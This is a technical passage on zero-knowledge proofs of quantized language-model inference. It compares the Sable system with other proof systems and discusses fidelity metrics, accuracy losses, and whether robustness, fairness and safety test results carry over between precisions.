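Without this check, a prover could change the reply by choosing a different scale. In steps of 1/1,024, the example activations are 1,229, 358 and −2,601. Sable's rule divides them by 32 and gets 38, 11 and −81. Dividing by 1,024 would give 1, 0 and −3, which are also correctly rounded but much less precise. To rule this out, the prover has to identify a value that wouldn't fit at the next smaller scale. Here that value is −2,601, because 2,601/16 is about 163, which is above the limit of 127. The check adds only a few values per row.

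Queries, keys and values have fixed scales in Sable, so the proof can skip this check for them, but unusually large entries get clipped. A few other steps have neither adaptive scales nor clipping. For example, if an input to the SiLU table is outside the range ±16,384, the integer function has no defined output and an honest prover must stop. A dishonest server could falsely claim this happened to avoid answering. If the weights are open, the client can check the claim by running the function itself.

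### How other systems handle the arithmetic

In 2022, Kang and colleagues proved the output of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 8-bit weights and activations. They replaced floating-point scales with ratios of integers, a/b. For example, converting 333 units of 0.0002 into units of 0.001 means multiplying by 1/5, which gives 66.6 before rounding. They used the same b in every layer, so one lookup table could handle all the rounding and clipping. They also kept a and b at low precision, which reduced accuracy slightly but made proofs much faster.

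Qu and colleagues used integer ratios again in zkGPT (2025), which proves the small language model GPT-2. They also merged neighbouring rounding steps where possible, reducing the number of range checks.

Kang and colleagues used a 254-bit prime, and according to Solberg, zkLLM and zkGPT also use large primes. Ordinary sums can't wrap in such systems, but each number takes up several machine words. Sable fits each number into one 32-bit word but needs all the extra bounds. Even with a large prime, rounding needs range checks, because a prover can still supply a false quotient.

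Solberg also objects that zkLLM and zkGPT approximate functions such as softmax without specifying which integers the served model must produce. In zkLLM, the prover shifts each row of scores so that the exponentials add up to 1, and the proof checks the total instead of the shift. Rounded values rarely add up to exactly 1, so the check must tolerate a small error, and more than one answer may pass. This matters more to a provider that must reproduce the proved reply exactly than to someone checking whether an answer is roughly right.

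Wang's ZK-DeepSeek, an integer version of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, uses much wider numbers. It stores 32-bit or 64-bit integers and computes mostly in 64 bits, so quantizing the model increased its size from 680 GB to 2.5 TB. Wang also approximated extremely rare weight values that didn't fit the chosen range. He computes exponentials as powers of two. For example, e^(−2) is about 2^(−2.885). A table supplies 2^(−0.885), about 0.541, and shifting right by two binary places gives 0.135. He benchmarked only selected components of the model.

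*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves inference for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. Yoon and colleagues describe its quantization scales as signed and symmetric, meaning the integer range is centred on zero. *NanoZK* (2026), a preprint, uses 16-bit tables for softmax, SiLU and RMSNorm. Its largest measured proof of a full transformer block is at width 128, compared with 5,120 in Qwen2.5-32B, so its results provide little evidence about wraparound or outliers in large models.

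| System | Models | Integers and scales | Functions such as softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, 2022 | MobileNet v2 | 8-bit values; integer ratios | Softmax left out; one table for rounding and clipping |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Language models up to 13 billion parameters | Scaled and rounded values; large prime | Tables, with softmax inputs split into digits |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | Integers of a chosen width; integer ratios | Exponential table; range checks for division and roots |
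| ZK-DeepSeek, 2025 | Parts of DeepSeek-V3 | 32-bit and 64-bit storage; power-of-two scales | Table of fractional powers of two, plus shifts |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2, Gemma 3 | Signed symmetric scales | Lookup tables |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, two Qwen3 models | 8-bit inputs to most products, 24-bit residual stream; power-of-two scales | Tables for exponentials, SiLU, reciprocals and inverse roots |

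### What a sound proof establishes

A sound Sable proof shows that the reply is the integer function's output, given everything fixed in the proof's statement. Solberg shows that the equations allow only one result at each step, so the prover can't choose a more convenient rounding or a different token.

The conversion happens before the proving starts, so the proof doesn't cover the rotation, the calibration text, the choice of fixed scales or the rounding of the weights. The statement being proved doesn't involve the BF16 checkpoint either. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that when the weights are hidden, a valid proof doesn't necessarily show that they do useful work.

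A verifier can reject an answer that is closer to the original model's than the one the integer function gives. In the dot-product example, the integer function returns 333, which represents 0.0666. A prover that substituted 384, which represents the true value of 0.0768, would fail the check.

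## Measuring how far the proven function departs from the original

A proof that an output came from the integer function is useful only if that function's outputs are good enough, which the proof doesn't show. To check this, someone has to run the integer version and the published checkpoint on the same inputs and compare the results.

### What to compare

Yoon and colleagues set a threshold ε for the fidelity error δ defined earlier. A conversion is acceptable if δ ≤ ε, and a developer then looks for the acceptable conversion that takes the fewest resources to prove. They suggest measuring d, the difference between two outputs, in the raw numbers, the next-token probabilities, and the results on tasks.

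Perplexity is the most common measure. A tester feeds the model an existing text and records the probability q_i that it gives to each token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln q_i).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/5 would have a perplexity of 5. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the tokens that appear in the text, and a higher probability on one token can cancel a lower one on another. Suppose the original model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the converted model gives them 0.1 and 0.4. Both have a perplexity of 5 on those tokens, although their predictions differ widely.

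KL divergence compares the two models directly, using the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. If the original gives token t the probability p(t) and the converted model gives it q(t), then

KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)).

The KL divergence between the original and converted models' next-token distributions is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Even a tiny divergence can change the reply. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49% and the converted model reverses them, the divergence is only 0.0008, but greedy decoding picks a different token. A shift from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40% has a divergence of 0.23, nearly 300 times as large, and leaves the greedy token unchanged.

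The agreement rate is the share of positions at which both models choose the same greedy token. A disagreement counts the same whether it comes from a near tie or a gross error. The rate also gives little information about sampling, where the probabilities of the other tokens matter too.

Task accuracy is closer to what customers care about, but it scores each reply only as right or wrong. If converting the model changes 50 answers from right to wrong and 50 others from wrong to right, the score stays the same.

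The right measure also depends on the purpose of the proof. Yoon and colleagues consider an audit that estimates whether a model was trained on a text by using the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. They therefore check whether the original and proven models assign their lowest probabilities at the same 20% of positions. Neither the agreement rate nor a question-answering score would test this.

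### Sable's accuracy

Solberg compared Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the BF16 checkpoint and with two 8-bit versions of kinds already in commercial use, FP8 and INT8 with SmoothQuant. SmoothQuant makes large activations easier to round by moving part of their scale into the weights. He simulated both 8-bit versions by rounding the values and then calculating in BF16. For the integer version he used software that, in his checks, produced the same logits and greedy tokens as the program that prepares the proof, so his results for that version describe the proven function itself.

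He ran three tests:

- WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia text. He cut the whole test portion into 145 windows of 2,048 tokens, which gave 296,815 predictions.
- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Each prompt included five solved examples, and the letter with the highest logit counted as the answer.
- GSM8K, a set of 1,319 arithmetic word problems. Each prompt included eight worked solutions. The model wrote up to 256 tokens with greedy decoding, and the final number had to match exactly.

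He repeated the tests on two Qwen3 models, with up to 1,024 tokens for each GSM8K answer.

| Model | Version | Perplexity | Change from BF16 | Agreement with BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | 5.151 | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | 5.186 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | INT8 | 5.231 | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| | Sable | 5.580 | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
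| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | 7.444 | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | 7.480 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | INT8 | 7.572 | +1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
| | Sable | 7.933 | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | 8.455 | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | 8.484 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | INT8 | 8.425 | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| | Sable | 8.618 | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

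On Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version chose a different greedy token from BF16 at 13.7% of positions, three times as often as FP8 did. Its typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token fell from 19.4% to 17.9%, and it got about 200 more MMLU questions wrong. The loss was clearly larger than that of ordinary 8-bit serving, so a customer can infer little about Sable's accuracy from the fact that it also uses mostly 8-bit numbers.

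A quantized model can also score about as well as the original while choosing different tokens. The share of positions at which the greedy token matched the actual text fell only from 62.0% to 60.4%, although 13.7% of the greedy tokens changed. Most of the changes must have either replaced one wrong token with another or offset each other in the accuracy figure. With INT8, Qwen3-30B-A3B had a slightly lower perplexity than with BF16, but it chose a different token at 4.5% of positions.

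The perplexity results depend on a paired comparison. Some windows of text are much harder to predict than others, so each perplexity for Qwen2.5-32B is uncertain by about ±0.33, and the ranges for BF16 and Sable overlap. But both versions were tested on the same windows, so Solberg resampled the windows 2,000 times and calculated the difference between the versions each time. This gave a 95% interval of 7.3% to 9.5% for the excess perplexity.

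Task scores need the same treatment. On GSM8K, 54 problems were solved only by the BF16 version of Qwen3-32B and 31 only by the integer version. McNemar's test uses only these problems and divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum: (54 − 31)/√85 = 2.5. Values beyond about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. For Qwen3-30B-A3B the counts were 50 and 32, which gives 2.0, a borderline result. Qwen2.5-32B lost 0.6 points, or about eight problems. If its two versions disagreed on roughly as many problems as the Qwen3 versions did, that loss could easily be due to chance.

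Solberg also looked for inputs on which the integer function is undefined. He found none in 3.45 million tokens of test prompts or in 160 sequences of 4,096 tokens designed to make it fail, such as random bytes and one token repeated throughout. An earlier version of the conversion had failed on seven rare first tokens in Qwen3-32B and two in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and he fixed those failures. The scan covered prompts but no generated text, and someone who knows the weights could still search for an input that fails.

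### From one token to a whole reply

An agreement rate of 86.3% sounds high, but it applies to a single token. If disagreements were independent, the chance that 20 successive tokens all match would be

0.863^20 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. At FP8's rate of 95.5% it would be about 40%. On the same assumption, Sable's first disagreement would come after seven tokens on average, well before the end of an ordinary sentence.

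Independence is only a rough assumption because disagreements cluster. Both models will almost certainly complete a familiar phrase the same way, but they are more likely to disagree at the start of a new paragraph, where many continuations are plausible. Suppose half of all 20-token passages have an agreement rate of 97% and the other half 75.6%. The average is still 86.3%, but the chance of a full match is 54% in the first group and 0.4% in the second, or 27% overall. Variation in the agreement rate between passages always makes long matches more common than the average rate alone would predict.

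The test also differs from real use because both models receive the same human-written text from WikiText-2 at every position, so one disagreement doesn't affect the next prediction. When each model generates its own reply, the measured rate no longer applies after the first token where the replies differ. Before then, agreement may be higher than on WikiText-2, because a model's own greedy text consists of tokens to which it assigns high probability.

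A different token doesn't necessarily make a reply worse. "The total is 12" and "In total, there are 12" differ from the first word but give the same answer. This helps explain how the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B could lose so little on GSM8K. The agreement rate is a better guide to whether a provider can prove a reply that came from the original model, since one different token is enough to make that proof fail. The same effect appears in the 192 FlashProve replies that Ticong describes, none of which matched throughout.

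### Where the accuracy goes

To locate the losses in Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg made individual steps of the integer function more precise, one at a time, keeping the others unchanged. The percentages below are shares of the gap in log perplexity between Sable and BF16.

| More precise step | Share of the gap removed | Agreement with BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 86.3% |
| Queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 | 37% | 88.6% |
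| Softmax in floating point | −2% | 86.3% |
| SiLU output with 4 more bits | −1% | 86.4% |
| One feed-forward product in 16 bits instead of 8 | 3% | 86.6% |
| All four | 36% | 88.8% |

Of these steps, only the queries and keys mattered. Replacing the technical text that sets the fixed scales with Wikipedia text removed only 1% of the gap, so an unsuitable calibration text wasn't the cause either. Solberg hasn't found the source of the remaining 63% of the gap. He suspects the 8-bit activations entering each matrix product and the 8-bit values in attention.

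If Sable used 12-bit queries and keys, the proof would need another rounding step for every attention score, because scores could reach 2^30 and the exponential table has only 2^23 entries. Solberg estimates that proofs would then take 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for 16,384.

The Qwen3 models lost accuracy in different places. In Qwen3-32B, rounding the input to the last matrix of each feed-forward block did the most damage. Leaving that input unrounded removed 57% of the gap, and using 12-bit queries and keys removed 21%. Adding a ninth bit to the feed-forward input would have removed 46%, and Sable could prove it with its existing checks. But in an earlier test this change improved perplexity and MMLU while lowering the GSM8K score, and Solberg didn't adopt it.

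In Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 12-bit queries and keys removed 145% of the perplexity gap with BF16, so perplexity fell below that of BF16. Raising the precision of nearly every tested step at once removed only 45%. Presumably some rounding errors happened to lower perplexity on this text, which is another reason not to treat a low perplexity as evidence that two models behave alike.

The conversion program's better split of the scales between queries and keys, described earlier, cut the excess perplexity from 8.6% to 6.6% on Qwen3-32B and from 4.1% to 1.9% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also raised their MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points. Conversions with and without this change have the same bit widths and take the same amount of work to prove, so a customer who saw only a list of number formats couldn't tell them apart.

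### Small margins and a change of style

With Sable, perplexity rose less for the Qwen3 models than for Qwen2.5-32B, but the Qwen3 models lost at least as much accuracy on MMLU and more on GSM8K. Solberg found two explanations.

The first concerns the margin between the logits of the best and second-best answers. On a sample of one MMLU question in seven, the median margin in BF16 was 8.3 for Qwen2.5-32B, 5.6 for Qwen3-32B and 5.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The integer versions' errors in this margin were similar for all three models, from 1.8 to 2.3. An error of 2 can change which answer ranks first only if the original margin was 2 or less.

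Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The second answer then overtakes the first about 31% of the time when the margin is 1, 2% of the time when it is 4, and almost never when it is 8. The same errors therefore change more answers in a less certain model. Solberg estimates that the smaller margins account for about 85% of the extra changed answers in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 60% of those in Qwen3-32B. The same reasoning suggests that a conversion will change answers most often on hard or ambiguous questions, which make up a small part of many test sets.

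The second explanation is a change in how Qwen3-32B writes. Given the GSM8K prompt, it sometimes begins with informal step-by-step reasoning ("Okay, let's see...") instead of a direct solution. The original BF16 model did this in 92 of 1,319 answers (7%), FP8 in 43, INT8 in 324, and Sable, the integer version, in 527 (40%).

| Qwen3-32B on GSM8K | Step-by-step answers | Correct among these | Correct among direct answers |
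|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 92 | 84.8% | 94.6% |
| Sable | 527 | 89.2% | 94.2% |

Within each style, the integer version did about as well as the BF16 original or better. If it had used the step-by-step style as rarely as BF16 and kept its own success rate in each style, it would have scored about 93.9% overall, the same as BF16. This estimate is rough because the problems that prompt a change of style may also be harder, but the loss seems to come mostly from choosing the step-by-step style more often at the start of the answer.

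A benchmark score can conceal such a change. The INT8 version used the step-by-step style more than three times as often as BF16 but scored slightly higher on GSM8K. Customers would notice the difference, since step-by-step answers are longer and cost more when the provider charges by the token. These answers can also hit a length limit before they reach the final number, so Solberg raised the limit to 1,024 tokens. He used no chat template, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary conversations. Qwen3-30B-A3B never changed style under the same prompt.

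### Nine models at different precisions

Sable is one design, so its results can't show which choices matter in general. Yoon and colleagues tested nine models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-30B-A3B, at many combinations of precision. Because building an integer program for each combination would have taken too long, they rounded each value to the chosen integer format, converted it back, and continued the computation in ordinary floating-point software.

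They first varied the bit width of either the weights or the activations and kept the other at 16 bits. With 8-bit weights, perplexity stayed below about 1.2 times that of BF16. With 8-bit activations, it rose more than tenfold in most models. Most models needed activations of at least 12 or 14 bits to come close to the original.

Scaling probably explains why this result differs from Sable's increase of 8.3% with 8-bit inputs to its matrix products. Yoon and colleagues used one fixed scale for each activation tensor, whereas Sable uses per-token scales and a rotation. A further test by Yoon's group supports this explanation. With 12-bit weights and activations, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, of 17.30 with fixed scales and 9.13 with per-token scales, compared with 9.12 in BF16. Per-token scales helped in 17 of 18 such comparisons.

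Lookup tables caused the largest failures. Yoon and colleagues kept weights and activations at 16 bits and replaced the nonlinear functions with tables of 65,536 entries. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B were unaffected, but perplexity rose 32-fold in Qwen2.5-14B, 131-fold in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and more than a thousandfold in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The cause was the inverse square root in RMSNorm. At one point in Qwen2.5-7B, the table had to cover inputs from 0 to about 65,461, so its entries were almost exactly 1 apart. About 66% of the inputs rounded to 0. The inverse square root changes fastest near 0. It is 5 for an input of 0.04 and about 1.6 for 0.4, but this table returns the same value for both. Every later calculation in the model then starts from badly scaled numbers.

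Increasing only the inverse-square-root tables to 24-bit inputs, with steps of 0.0039, brought all four models back to within about 0.3% of their perplexity without tables. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these tables alone raised perplexity by only 4%. The collapse appeared only when the other tables were present too, so testing each operation in isolation would not have revealed it. Sable's design avoids the coarse steps near zero by rescaling the sum of squares before the lookup.

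Perplexity again measured only part of the difference between the quantized and original models. With 16-bit weights and activations and the larger RMSNorm tables, Qwen2.5-14B had a KL divergence of 0.005 from BF16 on WikiText-2, and the two versions shared 96% of their five most likely tokens. At 12 bits the divergence was 0.10 and the overlap 86%. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse at 12 bits, with a divergence of 0.55 and an overlap of 65%.

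These results describe a partly simulated integer model. Yoon and colleagues left the following operations in floating point:

- the attention scores and the weighted sums of values that follow from them;
- the rotation of queries and keys by position, and the masking of later tokens;
- sums and averages, such as the mean square in RMSNorm;
- the selection of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

A complete integer version would add rounding errors in some of these places, so the 16-bit results are probably optimistic. Attention is a particular concern because Sable lost accuracy there in Qwen2.5-32B. The simulation also adds its own errors. In a check on nine matrix products from GPT-2 Small, 16-bit quantization changed the results by 0.07%, while running the simulation in BF16 changed them by 0.17%. The simulation is therefore good for finding large failures, but it can't show that a 16-bit conversion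 is nearly perfect.

### ZKTorch and FlashProve

Other developers of proof systems have published less about accuracy. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, describe a system that proves many kinds of model, using 12-bit quantization for the language model GPT-J and 10-bit for the rest. They compare the scores with those of the standard versions:

| Model and task | Score | ZKTorch | Reference |
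|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, summaries | ROUGE-1 | 43.47 | 42.99 |
| | ROUGE-2 | 20.26 | 20.12 |
| | ROUGE-L | 30.01 | 29.99 |
| BERT, language understanding | F1 | 90.10% | 90.87% |
| ResNet-50, image classification | Accuracy | 76.04% | 76.46% |
| RNN-T, speech recognition | Word error rate (lower is better) | 7.49% | 7.45% |

The differences are small, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the conversion doesn't degrade the models. But ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, so two versions of GPT-J could write very different summaries and get the same score. Chen and colleagues report no agreement rates or intervals, so their comparison supports a claim about average quality but not a claim that the converted model gives the same replies as the original. They also timed the GPT-J proof on an input of only two tokens, which is far too short for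 a summarization task.

The available figures for FlashProve come from Solberg's account of Anthropic's technical paper. The integer version of Llama 4 Maverick produced a different greedy token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of WikiText-2 passages and 9.4% on another. Its agreement rates were 93.2% and 90.6%, higher than Sable's on any of its three models. The models and passages differ, so this doesn't establish that FlashProve's conversion method is better.

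Solberg's summary doesn't specify whether "the 16-bit model" was Meta's original checkpoint or FlashProve's 4-bit weights run in 16-bit arithmetic. The figures include the degradation caused by the 4-bit weights only if the reference was the original checkpoint. Solberg also notes that Anthropic ran no task benchmarks. The difference between 6.8% and 9.4% shows how much the result can depend on the choice of text, even within one collection.

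### A test protocol

A customer or auditor can turn these lessons into an acceptance test and run it before signing a contract and again whenever the identifier changes.

1. Fix both models. The reference is a specific revision of the published checkpoint. The candidate is the integer function behind the registered commitment, run on software that reproduces it bit for bit. A floating-point simulation is not enough.
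2. Collect inputs from the intended use, with the real chat template and system prompt, and exclude any text that the conversion program used to set its scales. Include the longest prompts that customers will send. Solberg's WikiText-2 windows had 2,048 tokens and his GSM8K prompts about 1,330 on average, so his results say little about the extra rounding that Sable applies beyond 4,096 positions.
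3. Run both models on the same inputs with the same settings. On fixed texts, record perplexity, KL divergence and agreement. On generated replies, record task results, length, format and refusals. An FP8 version makes a useful yardstick, and a second run of the original under a different load shows how far it departs from itself.
4. Calculate intervals for the differences by resampling whole prompts or documents. Neighbouring tokens share a context, so treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow. For right-or-wrong tasks, report the changes in both directions as well as the net change.
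5. Before seeing any results, write down the largest acceptable loss on each measure. The candidate passes only if the whole interval is within the limit.

The last rule requires evidence that the conversion is acceptable. If a test only looks for a statistically significant loss, a provider can easily pass it by using too few questions for any loss to reach significance.

On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B lost 1.7 points, and the counts of 54 and 31 give a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.1 points. If the contract allowed a loss of 2 points, the candidate would fail the rule despite its acceptable measured loss, because the true loss could be as large as 3.1 points. With four times as many problems and the same measured loss, the interval would be half as wide, about 1.1 to 2.4 points, and the candidate would still fail.

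The limits depend on the use. A customer who already accepts FP8 could allow a 1% rise in perplexity and require 95% agreement on WikiText-2. FP8 would meet both limits on Qwen2.5-32B, while Sable would miss both by a wide margin. A customer who only needs correct answers to arithmetic problems could ignore the agreement rate and set limits on accuracy and length. Safety behaviour needs its own tests and limits, since none of these measures covers it.

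## Whether test results and certificates carry over between precisions

A developer may already have run safety tests, a fairness audit or a formal robustness analysis on the published checkpoint. Repeating them on the proven function takes time and money. Whether the developer can skip repeating them depends on how close the original model's decisions were to changing.

### When rounding can't change the answer

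Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. When its second input is zero, only one neuron matters. The first class then scores max(0, 0.9x − 0.63), where x is the first input, the second class always scores 0.01, and the network picks the class with the higher score. For x = 0.7 the scores are 0 and 0.01, so it picks the second class. For x = 0.8 they are 0.09 and 0.01, so it picks the first.

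The 4-bit version rounds the input, the weight and the neuron's result to multiples of 1/15. The input 0.7 becomes 11/15 and the weight 0.9 becomes 14/15, so their product is 0.684 instead of 0.63. Subtracting 0.63 leaves 0.054, which rounds to 1/15, or 0.067. This is more than 0.01, so the label changes to the first class. For x = 0.8, the first score rises from 0.09 to 0.133 and the label stays the same.

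The margin m(x) is the distance between the two scores, 0.01 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. If rounding can change this distance by at most E(x), the label is safe whenever

m(x) > E(x).

In this example the step is s = 1/15, and

E(x) = (14/15)(s/2) + x(14/15 − 0.9) + s/2.

The three terms allow for rounding the input, the weight and the result. E is 0.088 at x = 0.7, 0.091 at 0.8 and 0.094 at 0.9. Only x = 0.9, with a margin of 0.17, satisfies the inequality. At 0.8 the label did not change, although the margin was too small to guarantee that. When several scores can each move by up to e, the margin between the top two must exceed 2e to guarantee the label, because one can fall while the other rises.

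Using more bits shrinks the worst-case error, but it can still make a particular answer worse. The same rounding rule gives these results for x = 0.7:

| Bits | Input × weight | First score | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.630 | 0 | Second |
| 3 | 5/7 × 6/7 = 0.612 | 0 | Second |
| 4 | 11/15 × 14/15 = 0.684 | 0.067 | First |
| 5 | 22/31 × 28/31 = 0.641 | 0 | Second |

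A network can pass a test at 3 and 5 bits but fail it at 4, so a tester who tried only 3 and 5 would wrongly conclude that 4 was safe. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that robustness to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input meant to cause a wrong answer, can also rise or fall as the number of bits increases. A network that passes a test at 4 and 16 bits may therefore still fail it at 8.

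### Certificates that rounding invalidates

A robustness certificate states that every input within a distance ε of a given input gets the same label, including inputs that nobody has tested. Verification software proves this mathematically, and the proof has to assume a particular kind of arithmetic.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, point out that most verification methods assume that networks compute with exact real numbers, which no computer does. They describe a network built by Giacobbe's group that meets a specification at some precisions and violates it at others. The group also observed such discrepancies in networks found in practice. A certificate for the real-number or 32-bit version of a network therefore guarantees nothing about the 8-bit version.

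Even ordinary floating-point error can invalidate a robustness certificate. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved a verifier's claim that a trained network was robust, though they started from synthetic inputs instead of real test images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations for unaltered test images, within the certified distance. The rounding errors in these attacks are far smaller than those of an 8-bit conversion.

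One remedy is to verify the quantized network itself, including its rounding and clipping, but this is harder. Verifying a real-number network that uses ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero, is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be more difficult. An 8-bit ReLU neuron also has 256 steps instead of the two straight pieces of the real-number version.

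*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that models quantization the way the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch performs it. It writes each rounding step as a pair of inequalities, much as a proof system does. The tool first looks for a counterexample and tries a quick proof from value ranges, then runs a slow exact method only if both fail. It handled networks more than twice as large as those earlier tools could handle, but they were still small image classifiers.

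### Checking the margin while the model runs

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen take another approach with a system called CoMPAQt. It doesn't ask whether the quantized network is robust, only whether its label matches the original network's. For each class c, it computes a limit

d_c = the largest margin with which the quantized network ever chooses c when the original chooses something else.

Because the maximum covers every possible input, if the quantized network later outputs c with a margin above d_c, the original network must also output c, and there is no need to run it. If the margin is too small, CoMPAQt repeats the calculation at a higher precision and, as a last resort, runs the original network.

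For a network that reads handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, the results on test images were:

| Precision | Label guaranteed to match | Label actually matched |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 13.95% | 98.66% |
| 12-bit | 90.98% | 99.91% |
| 16-bit | 99.42% | 99.99% |

At 8 bits the guarantee covered about one image in seven, although almost all the labels matched. A limit that holds for every possible input has to allow for the worst one, which may look nothing like a real digit. By falling back to higher precision, CoMPAQt still reproduced every label of the original across the networks tested, with 3.8 times less multiplication work on average.

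A proof of inference could in principle include this check. The prover would show that the integer model's margin exceeds d_c, so the customer would know that the original model gives the same label. This would close the conversion gap for that one answer without measuring the average gap.

One obstacle is that the time needed to find d_c grows exponentially with the bit width times the number of neurons. Even for these tiny networks, finding each limit often took more than an hour. The other obstacle is that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen treat the original network's values as real numbers, so their guarantee doesn't cover floating-point error, the weakness that Jia and Rinard exploited.

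### PANDA: a robustness certificate with hidden weights

The verification tools above require access to the weights. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for proving that a network is robust around a given input without revealing its weights. It builds on CROWN, a verification algorithm that works through the network layer by layer, computing upper and lower limits on each neuron's value when the input changes by up to ε. If the upper limit on every other class's score minus the predicted class's score is zero or less, the label can't change within that range.

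The prover runs CROWN in integers, commits to the weights and all the intermediate bounds, and proves that each step follows CROWN's rules. A lookup table covers only separate points of a curved function such as the sigmoid, but Zhong and colleagues show that checking a linear bound at four points is enough to prove it holds over a whole interval.

PANDA handled networks with up to 2.9 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as earlier systems of its kind. For the largest ReLU network, a proof took 226 seconds to generate and 9.6 seconds to check. Each proof covers the neighbourhood of one input. The published program uses versions of the cryptographic tools that lack zero knowledge, and Zhong and colleagues warn against using it to protect secret weights.

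The quantization affects the certificate itself. PANDA's rescaling rule always rounds down, which is safe for a lower limit but can make an upper limit too low. For example, if the exact upper limit on a rival's lead is 0.3 of a step, the rule rounds it down to 0. The claim that the rival never leads then passes the check, although the exact calculation doesn't support it.

Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by comparing PANDA's final limits with those of ordinary CROWN. They describe the drift between the two as limited to single-digit percentages. It ranged from −0.29% to 6.33% at 14 bits, but it was −12.60% for a very small network at 8 bits, measured on a single test. PANDA certified every claim that CROWN certified.

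This comparison shows that rounding rarely, if ever, makes PANDA reject a good claim at these settings. It can't reveal a false certificate, because the tests included only claims that CROWN had already certified. To find out whether PANDA accepts bad claims, a tester would have to try claims that CROWN rejects, especially those CROWN rejects narrowly.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a valid proof shows only that the integer form of the certification rules holds. They haven't established that this makes the quantized network robust, and they don't claim that it makes the real-number or floating-point network robust. They point to Azkaban, another system from 2026, which uses interval analysis to keep certificates valid despite quantization but has slower and larger proofs. Interval analysis tracks a lower and an upper limit for each value, rounding the lower limit down and the upper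 limit up so that the true value stays between them.

### Fairness audits

A fairness audit usually compares rates, such as the share of each group's applicants that a model approves. Rounding can change a decision only for people whose scores are close to the threshold, so its effect on a group's rate depends on how many people in that group have such scores.

Suppose rounding moves a score by at most 0.05, and 2% of men and 12% of women score within 0.05 of the threshold. The approval rate can then change by at most 2 points for men and 12 for women, so the gap between them can change by at most 14. If an audit found a gap of 3 points and the limit was 5, its result would not carry over to the converted model. If only 0.2% of men and 0.5% of women scored that close to the threshold, the gap could grow to at most 3.7 points and the audit result would carry over.

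Giacobbe and colleagues found that the number of bits affected the gender bias of a model that predicts students' grades. So a provider that proves its decisions came from an integer model can't rely on a fairness audit of the floating-point version without an argument like the one above.

### Refusals and harmful replies

None of these certificates is practical yet for a large language model. Qwen2.5-32B has about 11,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the PANDA tests, and its reply depends on a long series of token choices. Guaranteeing that a 200-token reply stays the same would require showing that the margin exceeds the rounding error at all 200 positions. Evidence about a language model's safety therefore comes from running it on test prompts and judging the replies.

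The results of such a test don't automatically transfer to the converted model. A model's first few words often show whether it will refuse a harmful request. Conversion can change those words, as it did in Solberg's integer version of Qwen3-32B. His accuracy tests included no harmful requests, so they can't show whether such a change affects refusals.

General accuracy is a poor substitute for a safety test because harmful replies are rare. Suppose the original model complies with 10 of 1,000 harmful requests. The converted model refuses 5 of those 10 but complies with 15 that the original refused, for a total of 20. Its refusal rate falls only from 99% to 98%, but it gives twice as many harmful replies. McNemar's test, described earlier, gives (15 − 5)/√20 = 2.2, so a change this large is unlikely to arise by chance.

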